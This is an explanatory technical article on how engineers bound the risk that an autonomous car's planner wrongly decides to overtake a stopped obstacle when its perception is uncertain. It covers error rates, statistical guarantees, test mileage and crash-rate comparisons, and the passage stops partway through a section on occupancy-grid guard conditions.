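# Bounding the risk of an autonomous vehicle's manoeuvre decisions when its perception is uncertain

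## The driving loop and what a bound on risk promises

An autonomous vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates based on data from its cameras and other sensors. The data contains errors. A detector can miss a cyclist against a low sun, and a classifier can mistake a pedestrian for a waste bin. Engineers cannot remove all such errors, so they try to limit how often an error leads to a dangerous action and, where possible, to prove that the limit holds. Their methods come from formal verification (the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), control engineering and statistics. These methods already matter on public roads, where Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

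### One decision, several times a second

Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, consider a car that comes up behind an obstacle, such as a trash container, on a two-lane road. The car can stop and wait, or it can move into the oncoming lane, pass the container and return. Passing is acceptable only if the oncoming lane stays free for long enough. If the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds, and the car and an oncoming car approach each other at a combined 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the lane has to be free for at least 100 metres.

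Cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, supply the raw data. Neural networks turn the data into percepts, which are individual outputs such as "pedestrian in this grid cell" and may be wrong. Fränzle and Hein collect the percepts in an occupancy grid, a map of the surroundings in which each occupied cell is labelled with the object that the classifier found there. The manoeuvre planner, which chooses what the car does next, then evaluates a guard condition, a logical test on percepts that must be true before a critical manoeuvre may start. For the container, the test requires that something blocks the car's own lane, and that the oncoming lane holds no pedestrian within 20 cells ahead, no car within 40 and no motorcycle within 60. If the test is true, the car pulls out. Its motion changes the view, so the sensors take new data and the loop repeats.

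The planner never has access to the situation, meaning the true state of the traffic around the vehicle, but only to percepts. A false clearance occurs when a guard condition comes out true although the manoeuvre is unsafe in the actual situation, and a bound on risk limits how often this happens. A planner could avoid false clearances altogether by never pulling out, but the car would then be stuck until someone removed the container. Fränzle and Hein therefore look for the test with the highest availability (how often the planner permits a manoeuvre that is safe) among the tests that keep false clearances under the limit.

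The planner has to do this while the car is moving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume a delay of 0.3 seconds between sensor and actuator. In that time the two cars in the example come 7.5 metres closer to each other, so a bound that takes a minute to compute is useless here, however tight it is. Handling new situations is harder than computing quickly. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers cannot foresee at design time every situation a vehicle will meet. For example, nobody has tested this container with this cyclist beside it in this rain. Engineers can measure error rates and work out formulas in advance, but the planner has to apply them to a new case.

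The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers the resulting hazards, in which harm arises without any fault. For example, an intact camera and correctly running software may fail to detect a pedestrian. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor.

### Whether it exists, what it is, where it is

Existence uncertainty concerns whether an object is there at all. Suppose a motorcycle approaches in the oncoming lane and no detector registers it. Its cells in the grid stay empty and the guard condition comes out true. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for LiDAR-based detectors, calls this failure silent because the planner gets no indication that anything is missing. The opposite error, a phantom object, reduces availability. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, a tracking program kept a phantom some 20 metres ahead of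 the car for 19 seconds. By their measure, braking for it would have needlessly slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, about 26 km/h.

Class uncertainty is uncertainty about what an object is. Some misclassifications are harmless because the car has to go around the object whether it is a container or a tyre. Others change the decision. For example, the test requires the lane to be clear of motorcycles for 60 cells but of pedestrians for only 20. If the classifier labels a motorcycle 50 cells away as a pedestrian, the lane passes the test even though the motorcycle is too close.

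State uncertainty concerns where the object is and how fast it moves. An oncoming car may be 95 metres away when the percept gives 110, or be driving at 70 km/h when the percept gives 50. These errors have a size, so a planner can allow for them with a safety margin. It cannot do this for a missed object, which has no measured distance. Fränzle and Hein judge that existence and class errors, which margins do not cover, remain relatively high in current systems.

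### Crash rates and detection errors

Human driving is the benchmark for an autonomous vehicle's safety. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

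The longest record for automated cars is Waymo's own. It covers surface streets but not freeways, and the company raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Researchers used crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and crashes too minor to report to the police, they counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human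 drivers* (2026) gives the absolute rates from that study.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR data from the same scenes in nuScenes, a public dataset with a hand-checked box around every relevant object. Both detectors missed 31.2% of the 187,544 objects. The share was 37.1% for pedestrians and 46.0% for bicycles, and it rose with distance, from 5.2% within 10 metres to 58.3% beyond 50 metres. The car behind the container has to look 100 metres ahead, so its decision depends on the range where these detectors missed the largest share of objects.

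| What the rate counts | Rate | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in US traffic, 2025 | 1.10 | 100 million vehicle miles | NHTSA |
| Injury crashes, human drivers | 3.77 | million miles | Waymo |
| Injury crashes, driverless Waymo cars | 0.67 | million miles | Waymo |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse, human drivers | 0.21 | million miles | Waymo |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse, driverless Waymo cars | 0.01 | million miles | Waymo |
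| Police-reportable crashes, human drivers | 4.06 | million miles | TechSpot |
| Police-reportable crashes, driverless Waymo cars | 1.28 | million miles | TechSpot |
| Objects that neither detector found | 31.2 | 100 annotated objects, frame by frame | Cao and colleagues |

The last row is on a very different scale from the others, as a rough conversion shows. These nuScenes scenes have 6,019 frames, so a frame holds about 31 objects, of which the two detectors miss about ten. At two annotated frames per second, that is about 70,000 misses per hour of driving. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles come to one in about 75,000 hours. The miss rate doesn't describe any actual car, because Cao and colleagues tested two academic detectors separately, each on one sensor, while a production vehicle fuses its sensors and tracks objects over time. They also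 counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true box enough, so some of the misses are objects that the detector found in slightly the wrong place.

Most of the gap between the two numbers has ordinary explanations. A detector that overlooks one parked car for ten seconds adds twenty misses to the count, even if the car is on the far side of a fence. Kaul and colleagues estimated how hard each error in two datasets would make the vehicle brake or swerve, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical one. Discarding those errors shrinks the count by a factor of only about 3 to 14, while the gap is many powers of ten wide. The errors that remain can be serious. In one recording, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data lost a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

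Better scores on the usual benchmarks do not necessarily make driving safer. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that some detectors that rank high on standard measures do noticeably worse on one that emphasises dangerous errors in an object's position. The planner therefore has to choose manoeuvres that remain safe despite most perception errors.

### One in a million of what?

Risk here means the probability of an unsafe decision, in which the planner starts a manoeuvre that is not safe in the actual situation. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) instead defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, which gives a head-on crash more weight than a scrape. That definition is better for comparing two imperfect manoeuvres, but it needs a model of how much harm each kind of impact does. If severity is constant, it reduces to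 the probability of a collision. A plain probability doesn't require a model of harm, but it treats a dented bumper and a death alike.

The risk limit, written θ, is the highest probability that society or a regulator accepts, and it needs a unit to be meaningful. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for crashes of automated cars. We can't rank these three by strictness without knowing how many items a robot handles in an hour.

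The same problem arises within a single car, where a limit that sounds extremely strict per decision can be lax per mile. Suppose the planner behind the container evaluates its guard condition ten times a second, and each evaluation carries a risk of one in a million. The car waits 5 seconds, which makes 50 evaluations, and a single false clearance is enough to send it into the oncoming lane. The risk for the whole encounter is at most the sum, 50 in a million, and at least one in a million. It is close to the lower figure if the errors repeat, so that a motorcycle missed in one frame is missed in all of them. With two such encounters an hour, the upper figure gives one unsafe start in 10,000 hours, or five per million miles at 20 miles per hour. That is more than the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles of human drivers, although not every unsafe start ends in an injury.

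A limit on risk must also state which encounters its probability covers. Suppose a motorcycle is close in one encounter out of 1,000, and the planner overlooks a close motorcycle once in 100 times. The risk is one in 100,000 averaged over all encounters, but one in 100 when a motorcycle is close. A planner with a limit of one in 10,000 per encounter would meet it on average but exceed it a hundredfold in the encounters with a close motorcycle. The average also depends on traffic. In a city where motorcycles are close in one encounter out of ten, the same car's average risk rises to one in 1,000, even though its detectors work exactly as before.

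### Three kinds of promise

He and colleagues distinguish proofs that a system is safe in every possible scenario from proofs that its failure rate, averaged over scenarios, stays below θ. They argue for the second kind because, to their knowledge, nobody has shown a road vehicle to be free of crashes in real traffic. Proofs about the failure rate also differ in how much they assume about perception errors. In the container example, the planner has measured the distance to an oncoming car and needs that car to be at least 100 metres away. How large the measured distance must be before the vehicle may pull out depends on those assumptions.

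A worst-case promise starts from a bound on the error. If the sensor's manufacturer guarantees that the measured distance never exceeds the true one by more than 30 metres, the planner waits until it measures 130 metres, so the true distance is at least 100. Every start is then safe, whatever the distribution of errors, as long as the guarantee is true. If fog produces an error of 40 metres, the promise no longer holds, and it gives no estimate of how often such errors occur.

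A promise under an assumed distribution replaces the bound with a probability model. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 8 metres, and θ is 1% per decision, the error exceeds 18.6 metres (2.33 standard deviations) in 1% of cases, so 118.6 measured metres suffice. Tolksdorf and colleagues provide an implementation that is fast enough for motion planning. They enclose both vehicles in slightly larger overlapping circles so that their collision probability errs on the high side, but this caution covers only the vehicles' shapes. If large errors are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the result can be too low, and the calculation will not show this.

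A distribution-free guarantee is calculated from recorded errors, without assuming the shape of their distribution. Suppose engineers measure the distance to 99 oncoming cars whose true distance they know, and the largest overestimate is 24 metres. If these 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then each of the 100 is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the next error exceeds 24 metres is therefore at most 1 in 100. A planner that needs a true gap of 100 metres can pull out at a measured gap of 124 metres with a risk of at most 1%. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that extends this argument.

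At a measured distance of 120 metres, only the planner that relies on the Gaussian curve pulls out. At 125 metres the distribution-free planner does too, while the worst-case planner still waits. The worst-case planner's extra margin protects the car in each single situation. The distribution-free planner's 1% bound, which comes from 99 recordings, is an average over recordings and drives, and the true risk on a foggy evening may be far higher. For a risk limit θ of one in a million, the argument from the largest error requires 999,999 recorded errors, all from conditions like those of the next drive.

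All three margins apply only to a car that has been detected. If the detector misses the car, there is no measured distance, so neither 18.6 metres nor 30 makes any difference. A worst-case planner would have to assume that any cell that looks empty may contain a car, and the autonomous vehicle would never leave its place behind the container. To let it pull out, the planner needs an estimate of how often the detector misses a car that is there.

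## Measured error rates combined with a worst case over traffic situations

Engineers can measure how often a detector misses a car by driving cars through a test lane, running the perception system on the recordings and counting its outputs. It is harder to establish how often the oncoming lane will hold a car when the vehicle next waits behind a container, because that frequency depends on the street, the hour and the season. A planner can keep its risk under a limit without knowing this frequency.

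### Why the unknown traffic mix drops out

Let s be a traffic situation, such as "a car is close in the oncoming lane" or "the oncoming lane is empty", and let P(o | s) be the probability that the perception system outputs the percept o in situation s. The planner π is a fixed rule that assigns a manoeuvre π(o) to each percept. Pulling out is unsafe if a car is close and safe if the lane is empty, while waiting is safe in both cases.

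In a situation s, the planner decides unsafely whenever the perception system outputs a percept to which the rule assigns a manoeuvre that is unsafe in s. This happens with probability

r(s) = sum of P(o | s) over all percepts o for which π(o) is unsafe in s.

Every term in this sum is an error rate that engineers can measure. The traffic enters only now. Let q(s) be the share of the planner's decisions that fall in situation s. These shares are unknown, but none is negative and together they make 1. The risk per decision is

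R = q(s₁) · r(s₁) + q(s₂) · r(s₂) + … + q(sₙ) · r(sₙ).

Let r* be the largest of the values r(s). If we replace every r(s) in the sum by r*, the sum can only grow, and it becomes r* times the total of the shares. That total is 1 for every possible traffic mix, so the shares disappear and what remains is

R ≤ r* = maximum over s of r(s).

The bound holds for any mix of traffic situations, whether in a village at dawn or on a ring road at five in the afternoon. No smaller number would hold for every mix, because a vehicle that met only the worst situation would have a risk of exactly r*. The proof assumes that the list of situations is complete and that the error rates on the road equal those in the tests. If snow covers the camera lenses, the error rates change and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

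When a manoeuvre takes many steps, finding r(s) requires more than adding up a few error rates. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier assigns each label to each true class. It combines this table with the car's controller in a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The paper uses the chain to compute how likely the car is to meet a formal safety requirement, in an example with a pedestrian on the pavement. The calculation assumes a given true state of the surroundings, so it gives r(s) for one situation, and the maximum of r(s) over situations again gives a bound for every mix.

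### Clear, unsure or occupied

In the following invented example there are two situations, and the perception system has three possible outputs.

| Percept | Probability if the lane is occupied | Probability if the lane is empty |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| unsure | 0.048 | 0.15 |
| occupied | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Waiting is always safe, and so is pulling out into an empty lane, so r(empty) is zero for any rule and the bound is the probability of pulling out when the lane is occupied. A planner that pulls out only on "clear" has a risk of at most 0.002 and an availability of 0.80. If it also pulls out on "unsure", the bound rises to 0.002 + 0.048 = 0.05 and the availability to 0.95. With a risk limit θ of 0.01 per decision, the planner has to wait on "unsure", so the vehicle misses one in five safe opportunities to pull out.

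Randomising the decision would recover a little of the lost availability. Suppose the planner always goes on "clear" and goes on "unsure" with probability one sixth. Its risk is then 0.002 + 0.048/6 = 0.01, exactly the limit, and its availability is 0.825. The practice is dubious, though, because a planner that draws again ten times a second soon draws "go".

With more than three percepts, the planner needs an order in which to admit them. It can rank them by how many times as likely each is with an empty lane as with an occupied one. This ratio is 400 for "clear" (0.80 against 0.002), about 3 for "unsure" and about a twentieth for "occupied". Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a choice between two hypotheses, admitting outcomes in descending order of this ratio gives the highest availability for any given risk.

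Fränzle and Hein consider the same choice over a whole grid of percepts. They propose an optimisation program that compares guard conditions which would all give the same verdict if every percept were correct, but can differ when some are wrong. It picks the most available condition that meets the limit θ. Sometimes no condition does, as in the small example at θ = 0.001. Even "clear" is too unreliable there, so a planner that does not randomise must wait forever unless the perception system improves.

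### The chance that a lane reported clear is occupied

A passenger might want to know something else, namely how likely the lane is to be occupied now that the perception system has output "clear". The bound of 0.002 does not answer this. By Bayes' rule, if the lane is occupied in a share b of all decisions, the chance is

0.002·b / (0.002·b + 0.80·(1 − b)).

The share b is the base rate, and the answer depends heavily on it.

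| Share of decisions with an occupied lane | Risk per decision, going only on "clear" | Chance that the lane is occupied after "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 0.0000025 |
| 20% | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| 90% | 0.0018 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.2 |

In the middle column the risk never exceeds 0.002, as the proof guarantees. In the right-hand column it approaches 1 as the base rate approaches 1. For example, if the lane is occupied 90% of the time, 10,000 decisions include 9,000 with an occupied lane, of which 18 produce a false clearance. The other 1,000 have an empty lane and produce 800 correct clearances. The vehicle therefore pulls out 818 times, and the 18 errors are 0.18% of all decisions but 2.2% of overtaking manoeuvres. A regulator who wants to limit the risk per overtaking manoeuvre therefore needs a figure for how often the lane is occupied. To keep that risk under 1% here,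 the lane may be occupied in at most about 80% of decisions.

The usual scores for detectors differ in the same way. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is a rate given the truth, so it carries over to a road with a different mix of traffic. Precision, the share of the detector's reports that are correct, changes with the mix even if the detector stays the same. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) similarly concludes for test metrics that a valid computation of risk needs the real-world frequencies of the scenes.

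A planner can avoid probabilities if it acts on the worst situation that could have produced the percept. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this for a car that follows a lane on a curving motorway. A "perception contract" gives, for every percept, the set of true states that may lie behind it. The method picks the riskiest state in this set, the one farthest from the centre of the lane, and the controller steers as though the car were there. The car provably never leaves its set of safe states as long as the true state always lies in the contract's set. For the container this is too strict. An occupied lane can produce "clear", though only two times in a thousand, so the riskiest state behind "clear" is an occupied lane and the vehicle never pulls out. With measured error rates, the planner can accept that possibility and know how much risk it is taking.

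### Planners that work with beliefs

Many planners do estimate the traffic situation. They maintain a belief, which is a probability for each possible situation, and update it by Bayes' rule with each new percept. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposed an architecture of this type. One part quantifies the perception system's uncertainty about objects, and another estimates what other drivers intend. The planner accounts for both uncertainties in a control policy that keeps the risk of collision under a threshold.

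A Bayesian planner can pull out more often because it takes into account how rare a situation is. On a quiet road where the lane is occupied in 0.1% of decisions, the chance that it is occupied after "unsure" is only about 0.03%. A Bayesian planner with a limit of 1% therefore pulls out and reaches an availability of 0.95, while the worst-case planner stays at 0.80. The gap widens when a rare situation is hard to perceive. Suppose tests show that the perception system outputs "clear" in 3% of encounters with a close motorcycle. The maximum over situations is then 0.03, so a worst-case planner with θ = 0.01 never pulls out. If a motorcycle is close in one decision out of 1,000, pulling out on "clear" adds only 0.003 percentage points to the average risk, which seems too little to justify waiting for ever. A Bayesian planner's belief can also include earlier sensor readings, such as a car detected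 a second ago that has since disappeared behind a van.

Estimates of perception error can also take driving conditions into account. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used hazard analysis and fault trees to find the environmental conditions that impair a function. They combined these conditions with the data and model uncertainties in a Bayesian network. During operation, the network takes current observations of the surroundings and returns an expected performance and a variance. Their case study is the object detector of an automated parking system. A planner with this information could drive less cautiously in good light than in rain, which it could not do using a single error rate for all weather.

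The weakness is that the planner gets no warning when its assumed occupancy rate is wrong. Suppose a diversion sends traffic down the quiet road, and the lane is now occupied in 30% of decisions while the planner still assumes 0.1%. The planner goes ahead when perception reports "unsure", and 12% of those manoeuvres lead into an occupied lane. The risk per decision is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, which is above the limit, but the planner calculates a figure far below the limit.

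Engineers often don't know the base rate but can cap it. If traffic counts show that the lane is occupied in at most 15% of such decisions, also going on "unsure" has a risk of at most 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, which satisfies θ = 0.01. This is still a worst case, but over a smaller set of traffic mixes, and it recovers the full availability of 0.95. It also changes who bears the risk, because the vehicle now pulls out in 5% of the encounters where the lane is occupied, instead of 0.2%. Whether that is acceptable is not a mathematical question. It depends on whether society sets its limit for the average decision or for each situation separately.

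### How many tests a small error rate requires

The probabilities in the example have to come from a finite number of tests. Suppose engineers record 10,000 encounters with an occupied lane and the system outputs "clear" in 12 of them. The observed error rate is 0.0012, but the true rate may be higher. The standard remedy, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is to use the largest error rate at which 12 or fewer errors in 10,000 trials would still have a probability of 5%. That rate is about 0.0019, so the table's figure of 0.002 would be a sound choice after such a test.

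This is an upper limit with 95% confidence. If engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most one campaign out of 20. The 95% describes the test campaign, while the 0.0019 applies to the next encounter with an occupied lane. Fränzle and Hein likewise write that developers know such rates "up to a confidence".

If the true error rate is p, the probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no error occurs, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So 300 trials without an error support a limit of 1%, 3,000 support 0.1%, and 3 million are needed for a limit of one in a million.

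Those trials have to be independent. A camera that films one oncoming car for 12 seconds at ten frames per second delivers 120 frames, but a detector that misses the car in one frame because of its colour will probably miss it in the next, so the 120 frames count as little more than one trial. Suppose a test vehicle meets two obstacles like the container in an hour and finds the oncoming lane occupied at one in five of them. It then collects one independent trial every two and a half hours, so 3 million trials take 7.5 million hours, or 150 million miles at 20 miles per hour. That is more than half of the driverless miles Waymo reports. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever developers retrain the detector.

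More situations require more trials. For the maximum over 50 situations to hold with 95% confidence, all 50 limits must hold at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to give each limit a confidence of 99.9%, so that the 50 chances of failure, 0.1% each, add up to 5%. Zero errors in n trials then support a limit of only 6.9/n, so each situation needs 6.9 million error-free trials to reach a limit of one in a million.

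Staged tests can reduce the required mileage. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into the rate of its trigger and the probability of the behaviour given that trigger. Engineers can estimate the two factors independently, each with its own confidence level. To bound the rate of missed objects, for example, they can count occupied lanes in ordinary traffic data and measure the miss rate on a test track, where they can occupy a lane whenever they need to. If the upper limit on each factor holds with 97.5% confidence, the product of the limits holds with at least 95% confidence. The paper also describes a similar split for false alarms of an emergency braking system, but simulations showed that field data alone was too sparse to estimate the second factor, so engineers needed additional samples.

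### Errors that an average hides

The traffic mix dropped out of the bound because the calculation handled each situation separately. Within a situation, a mix remains. Suppose the detector misses an oncoming car in 0.1% of encounters by day and in 2% at night, and 5% of the test data comes from the night. If the engineers list only one situation, "lane occupied", they measure

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

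A planner with a risk limit of θ = 1% pulls out by day and by night, because the measured average rate of 0.195% is well below the limit. But someone who drives only at night faces a risk of 2%, twice the limit and about ten times the measured rate. Although the 0.195% figure is valid whatever the shape of the detector's error distribution, it depends on night recordings making up 5% of the data, a condition that is not stated in a distribution-free guarantee.

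The remedy is to list "occupied by day" and "occupied at night" as two situations. The maximum is then 2%, and the planner can use its clock to pull out on "clear" by day and require more evidence after dark. This works only for differences that the engineers have thought of and recorded. The detector may do badly with matt black cars in low sun, for example, and the test data may have no column for that combination. The average miss rate does limit a hidden group's miss rate, because the group's misses cannot exceed the total. With an average of 0.195%, a group that makes up 5% of the data can have a miss rate of at most 0.195% / 0.05 = 3.9%. For a group that makes up 1%, the cap is 19.5%, which gives little assurance.

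The same problem arises with distance, which varies continuously. Detectors miss far more objects at long range than close by, so treating "car in the oncoming lane" as a single situation combines very different error rates. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that earlier models built on a distance-dependent confusion matrix ignore both this variation and sampling error. As a result, an unsafe system may pass verification.

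Cleaveland and colleagues' own method replaces each error rate with an interval. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, estimates how the detector's output changes within one distance cell, and confidence intervals allow for the limited data. The method uses these intervals in an interval Markov decision process, a model of the car's movement in which each transition probability can lie anywhere in its range. A program called a model checker then computes the lowest probability of staying safe over all values in the intervals and all choices the model leaves open. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this result is no higher than the true probability of staying safe. They tested the method on automatic emergency braking, with a synthetic detector and with the neural network YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. Its estimates erred on the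 safe side, while those from simpler models did not. The method still assumes that an S-shaped curve describes the detector, and a detector that works up to 40 metres and fails abruptly beyond that would not fit it well. The simulator also has fewer kinds of car and weather than a real road.

### Counting only the misses that lead to a crash

A bound that counts every miss is useless because most misses are harmless. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) starts from a particular hazard and works out which sequence of misses would cause it. It then bounds the probability of a crash by multiplying three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how often the dangerous sequence of misses occurs within it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.

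In the case study, a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and brakes gently. PointPillars, a detector for LiDAR data, processes ten frames per second. A physical model and simulations showed that the vehicle hits the stopped car if, starting 19.65 metres away, it accelerates instead of braking for 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames. A tracking program keeps a car in its records until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. For a collision, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames that the longest approach takes, and its errors on other cars don't count towards the 14.

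Salay and colleagues estimated the miss rate on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe by day in clear summer weather. They treated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, separately.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

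The probability of a dangerous sequence is at most 0.0001 per approach when the two kinds of scene are weighted by how common they are. Miss rates of several per cent in single frames thus combine into a far smaller risk over a sequence. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because their miss rate was estimated from only 67 frames and so has a wide margin of error. A few hundred more recordings of crowded streets would lower this bound more than a better detector would.

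Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each one, and calculate a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames per second, this bound comes to one crash in about 125 hours of driving, or roughly 3,100 miles, which is far worse than a human driver. The true rate is surely much lower, since not every intersection has a stopped car and not every sequence of 14 misses ends in a crash, but the bound itself would not satisfy any regulator.

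Two assumptions make the bound look better than the data warrants. Salay and colleagues calculate the margin from a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is poor when errors are few and would give an upper limit of zero for a test with no errors. The crowded scenes contain 3 misses in 67 frames, for which the exact binomial method gives an upper limit of 15.4% on the miss rate instead of 11.0%. The probability of 14 misses then rises from 0.002 to 0.036, and the final bound becomes about 16 times larger, at one crash in 8 hours.

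The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of this kind, the probability of 14 misses is at least 0.001, ten times the whole bound for an approach. Like the cars at night, unusual cars are a hidden group that the average miss rate of 5.2% does not show.

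The method has practical strengths that these figures don't affect. When developers retrain the detector, they only have to remeasure its miss rates, since the scenarios, their frequencies and the test data stay the same. The method also includes an explicit allowance for hazards that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating this allowance from the regulator NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The allowance would then be 0.6%, provided that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers.

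A count of dangerous misses treats a scrape and a fatal collision alike. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes work by Salay and colleagues that measures the "incurred severity" of a misperception, which is the difference between the worst harm the vehicle could cause by acting on the misperception and the worst harm it could cause by acting on a correct perception. They applied the measure to cases where one type of road user is mistaken for another, and left missed objects and wrong positions to future work.

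Kaul and colleagues' braking measure covers missed objects. It gives the hardest constant braking that a missed object would require, and one could set the threshold at the vehicle's braking limit, which is 2.86 metres per second squared in the case study with the stopped car. Such measures also have errors. In one of their recordings, the measure for evasive manoeuvres stayed high after both vehicles had stopped.

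Perception is also only one source of crashes. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) varied the driving policy's failure rate after a correct and timely percept from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and this rate dominated the safety of the whole system. Raising the failure rate after a perception error made little difference, because the model assumed that perception errors are rare. With miss rates like those of PointPillars on single frames, failures after perception errors could dominate instead, so the finding depends on how much of the error the tracking program removes.

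### The CONTROL project

In Germany, 24 companies and research institutions are working on the problem in the project CONTROL, short for "Controlling Risk for Highly Automated Transportation Systems Operating in Complex Open Environments". It covers both road vehicles and trains and runs from October 2025 to September 2028. Fraunhofer IKS, in *CONTROL*, gives the budget as 29 million euros. TU Ilmenau, in *More safety for autonomous driving in complex environments*, rounds it to 30 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy pays 16 million, and names Siemens and Valeo as the project's leaders. The project has the same title as an earlier white paper from the research network SafeTRANS. According to SafeTRANS's *White Paper of the Closing the Gap Initiative* (2025), experts from Bosch, ZF, Siemens and several universities took part in that initiative.

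The partners concentrate on situations that are too rare to test economically but frequent enough to matter. Taking a worst case over listed situations works poorly here, because each situation needs either its own test data or a place on a list that nobody can complete. The vehicle is meant to assess continuously whether it can still operate safely, and to slow down or steer around an obstacle when it is uncertain.

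Fraunhofer IKS is developing a sensor fusion method for cases where sensors contradict each other, for instance when the LiDAR detects an object in fog and the camera does not. The method is meant to quantify such contradictions in real time and adjust the vehicle's decisions to them. In the container example, a contradiction would act like the percept "unsure". The planner could allow for it if somebody had measured how often it occurs when the lane is occupied and how often when it is empty.

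*Towards a Unified Uncertainty-Calculus for Environment Perception* (Schleiß, 2025), from the same institute, provides some theory for this work. Engineers have long known how to calculate the risk from failing sensors in standard redundant designs, but not how a particular way of fusing contradictory measurements changes that risk. Schleiß proposes passing on both an expected and a safe value. If the LiDAR measures an oncoming car at 130 metres and the radar at 105, the expected distance might be 118 metres and the safe one 105. A vehicle that needs 100 metres to overtake could pull out and use the expected distance to plan a smooth return to its lane. If the radar measured 95 metres, the vehicle would have to wait, however small the uncertainty in the LiDAR's estimate.

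## Decisions that rest on many uncertain percepts

In the examples so far, the perception system summed up the oncoming lane in one word, such as "clear" or "unsure". A planner has to combine hundreds of smaller percepts to produce that word, one for each patch of road, and any of them can be wrong. Many of these errors make no difference. For example, a car still stops for a group of pedestrians at a crossing when its detector misses one of them. If every wrong percept made the summary wrong, the summary would be much less reliable than the individual percepts.

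In an earlier paper that shares the title *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) used this observation to calculate how often a whole guard condition fails. Fränzle and Hein then looked for guard conditions that fail less often. The large gains in their examples depend on the assumption that cells err independently, which real detectors violate.

### The grid and the overtaking guard

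The labels in the occupancy grid's cells come from an ontology, a hierarchy of object types in which vehicles include types such as cars, trucks and motorcycles. An atom is the smallest statement a guard condition can contain, such as "there is a car in this cell". Every atom has a true value and a percept.

For the container, Fränzle and Hein write the guard as "necessary and safe". "Necessary" is true if the grid shows an obstacle of any type in at least one of ten cells in the car's own lane, a region they kept small so that it fits into a drawing. "Safe" covers five rows of cells in the oncoming lane. In each row, the next 20 cells ahead must be free of pedestrians, the next 40 free of cars and the next 60 free of motorcycles. The check for cars also includes the car's own position and 4 cells behind it, and the check for motorcycles includes the car's own position and 1 cell behind it.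 That makes 5 × (20 + 45 + 62) = 635 atoms, all of which must be false.

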